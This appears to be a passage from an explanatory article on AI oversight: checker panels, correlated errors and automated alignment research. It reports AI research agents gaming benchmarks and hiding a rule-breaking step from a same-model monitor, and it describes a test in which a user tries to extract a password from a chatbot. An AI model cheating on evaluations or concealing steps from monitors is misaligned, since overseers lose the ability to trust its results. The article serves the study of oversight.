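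Christiano proposed two remedies. A more capable overseer could look for harmful side effects, using some insight into the weaker system's internal workings, and other methods could search for situations in which the system is likely to behave badly. He called both problems hard but saw no reason yet to be very pessimistic. If these methods worked, local checks could detect more errors. Questions such as how well a laboratory test predicts a model's behaviour after release would still require judgement, and a group of checkers could agree on a wrong answer without noticing a conflict.

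### What defined success in the experiments?

MAKER's million-step run had an outside standard for every move. Meyerson and colleagues put the strategy for solving the puzzle into each prompt and already knew the right answer at every step, so they could check how often mistakes coincided. When they ran one model twice on the same 10,000 random steps, it never made a mistake on the same step in both runs.

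In the full task, however, some steps were unusually hard for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. Both were wrong far more often when the system accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such answers made this less frequent. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, or using different models, to make errors less correlated.

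A panel of checkers can also work when there are many acceptable answers. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (September 2026), Watts and Sokol tested a system in which one model writes an answer and several copies of a checker vote on it independently. If too few approve, the model writes a new answer. In one test, a user insisted on a wrong solution to a maths problem. In the other, a user tried to trick a customer service chatbot into revealing a password.

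| Measure | Maths problem | Password |
|---|---|---|
| Failures without checkers | 62% | 22% |
| Chance that a checker approves a good answer | 73% | 95% |
| Chance that a checker approves a bad answer | 21% | 18% |
| Failures when four of six checkers must approve | 15.6% | 3.2% |

For the maths problem, the panel cost 6.6 times as much as a single answer. Watts and Sokol estimate that larger panels could reduce the failure rate on this problem to one in a trillion at about 50 times the original cost, if all bad answers are equally convincing. When they allowed for some bad answers being more convincing, their cost estimate rose to about 109 times the original.

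The researchers' guarantee requires that some safe answer has a higher approval rate than every unsafe one. They acknowledge that nobody can fully confirm this when the number of possible answers is enormous. Suppose checkers approve good answers 95% of the time, but one answer in 10,000 is a bad one that they approve 99% of the time. If 100 checkers must all approve, bad answers make up about 0.6% of those accepted, 60 times their original share. With 200 checkers, they make up about 28%. A sample of 100 answers, like the one behind the maths estimates, would probably contain none of these bad answers. In both tests, the researchers could recognise failures because they knew the correct solution and the password.

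*Odds Law* claims that if a checker is more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one, enough independent checks can make an accepted answer as reliable as desired. If the checker is equally likely to accept either, no number of checks helps.

The result also covers tasks that split repeatedly into smaller ones. Suppose each task splits into three, a model solves the smallest pieces correctly 55% of the time, and combining three correct results works 90% of the time. Without checks, the chance of a correct result is 15% after one level of splitting and 0.3% after two. Four levels of splitting produce 121 parts. If each part passes seven independent checks with a ratio of 4, the chance of any error in the whole task is at most 1%.

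This resembles a threshold theorem, but the theory assumes a function that determines which answers are correct and uses it to define the ratio. A checker with a ratio below 1 is also useful if its verdicts are reversed. But someone must first know that the ratio is below 1, and comparing the checkers' verdicts with one another is not enough alone to show this.

The agents in Chen and colleagues' study did work closer to real oversight. The researchers, some of them at the AI company Anthropic, studied ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, flattery of users and revealing private information. For each one, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and received scores on three to five public benchmarks. A separate program measured the results and rejected methods that clearly reduced the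 model's general abilities.

To check that the improvement was real, Chen and colleagues also used a benchmark the agents never saw. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on it for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and reduced misbehaviour in almost all simulated conversations designed to provoke it. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over to other tests.

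Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten kinds of misbehaviour. The agents' best method beat the best human idea in all seven cases. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

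People still chose the benchmarks that defined success, although AI models graded some of the answers. The operating system prevented the agents from accessing the hidden test data. Chen and colleagues picked these kinds of misbehaviour partly because benchmarks for them already existed, and contrasted them with problems such as scalable oversight, where success is hard to measure.

Chen and colleagues also found and excluded cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, some built training data to imitate a benchmark, and some hid a step that broke the rules. The agents and the monitor that approved each method's code were both based on Claude Opus 4.8. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that such a monitor could miss some of the mistakes its own model tends to make. The 2.4% includes only detected cheating.

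### Evidence that fails together

When no benchmark can settle whether an AI system is safe, developers have to combine many pieces of indirect evidence. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* warns that many of these pieces can be wrong for the same reason. The research agents share weights and training data, the human reviewers share biases, and the studies share methods and assumptions. An estimate that treats the studies as independent will then be too confident, even if each study is sound by itself.

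Suppose a new model is as likely to be scheming as safe. Ten studies then each produce a result that is three times as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. If the studies are independent, the odds that the model is safe rise to 59,049 to 1. Now suppose all ten depend on the same theory of how models behave, which has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, all ten studies would look reassuring whether or not the model is scheming. Taking that chance into account, the odds that the model is safe are only about 10 to 1, and more studies based on the same theory would hardly change them.

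Existing forms of recursive oversight don't solve this problem. Debate narrows an argument to one disputed step, but a safety estimate combines many uncertain findings. A judge could assess each finding correctly and still overlook how the findings depend on one another.

In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes, but a wrong estimate in AI safety could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. AI agents can also produce research faster than people can review it. One proposal is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can examine closely. A separate agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, to test whether they capture what the original research found.
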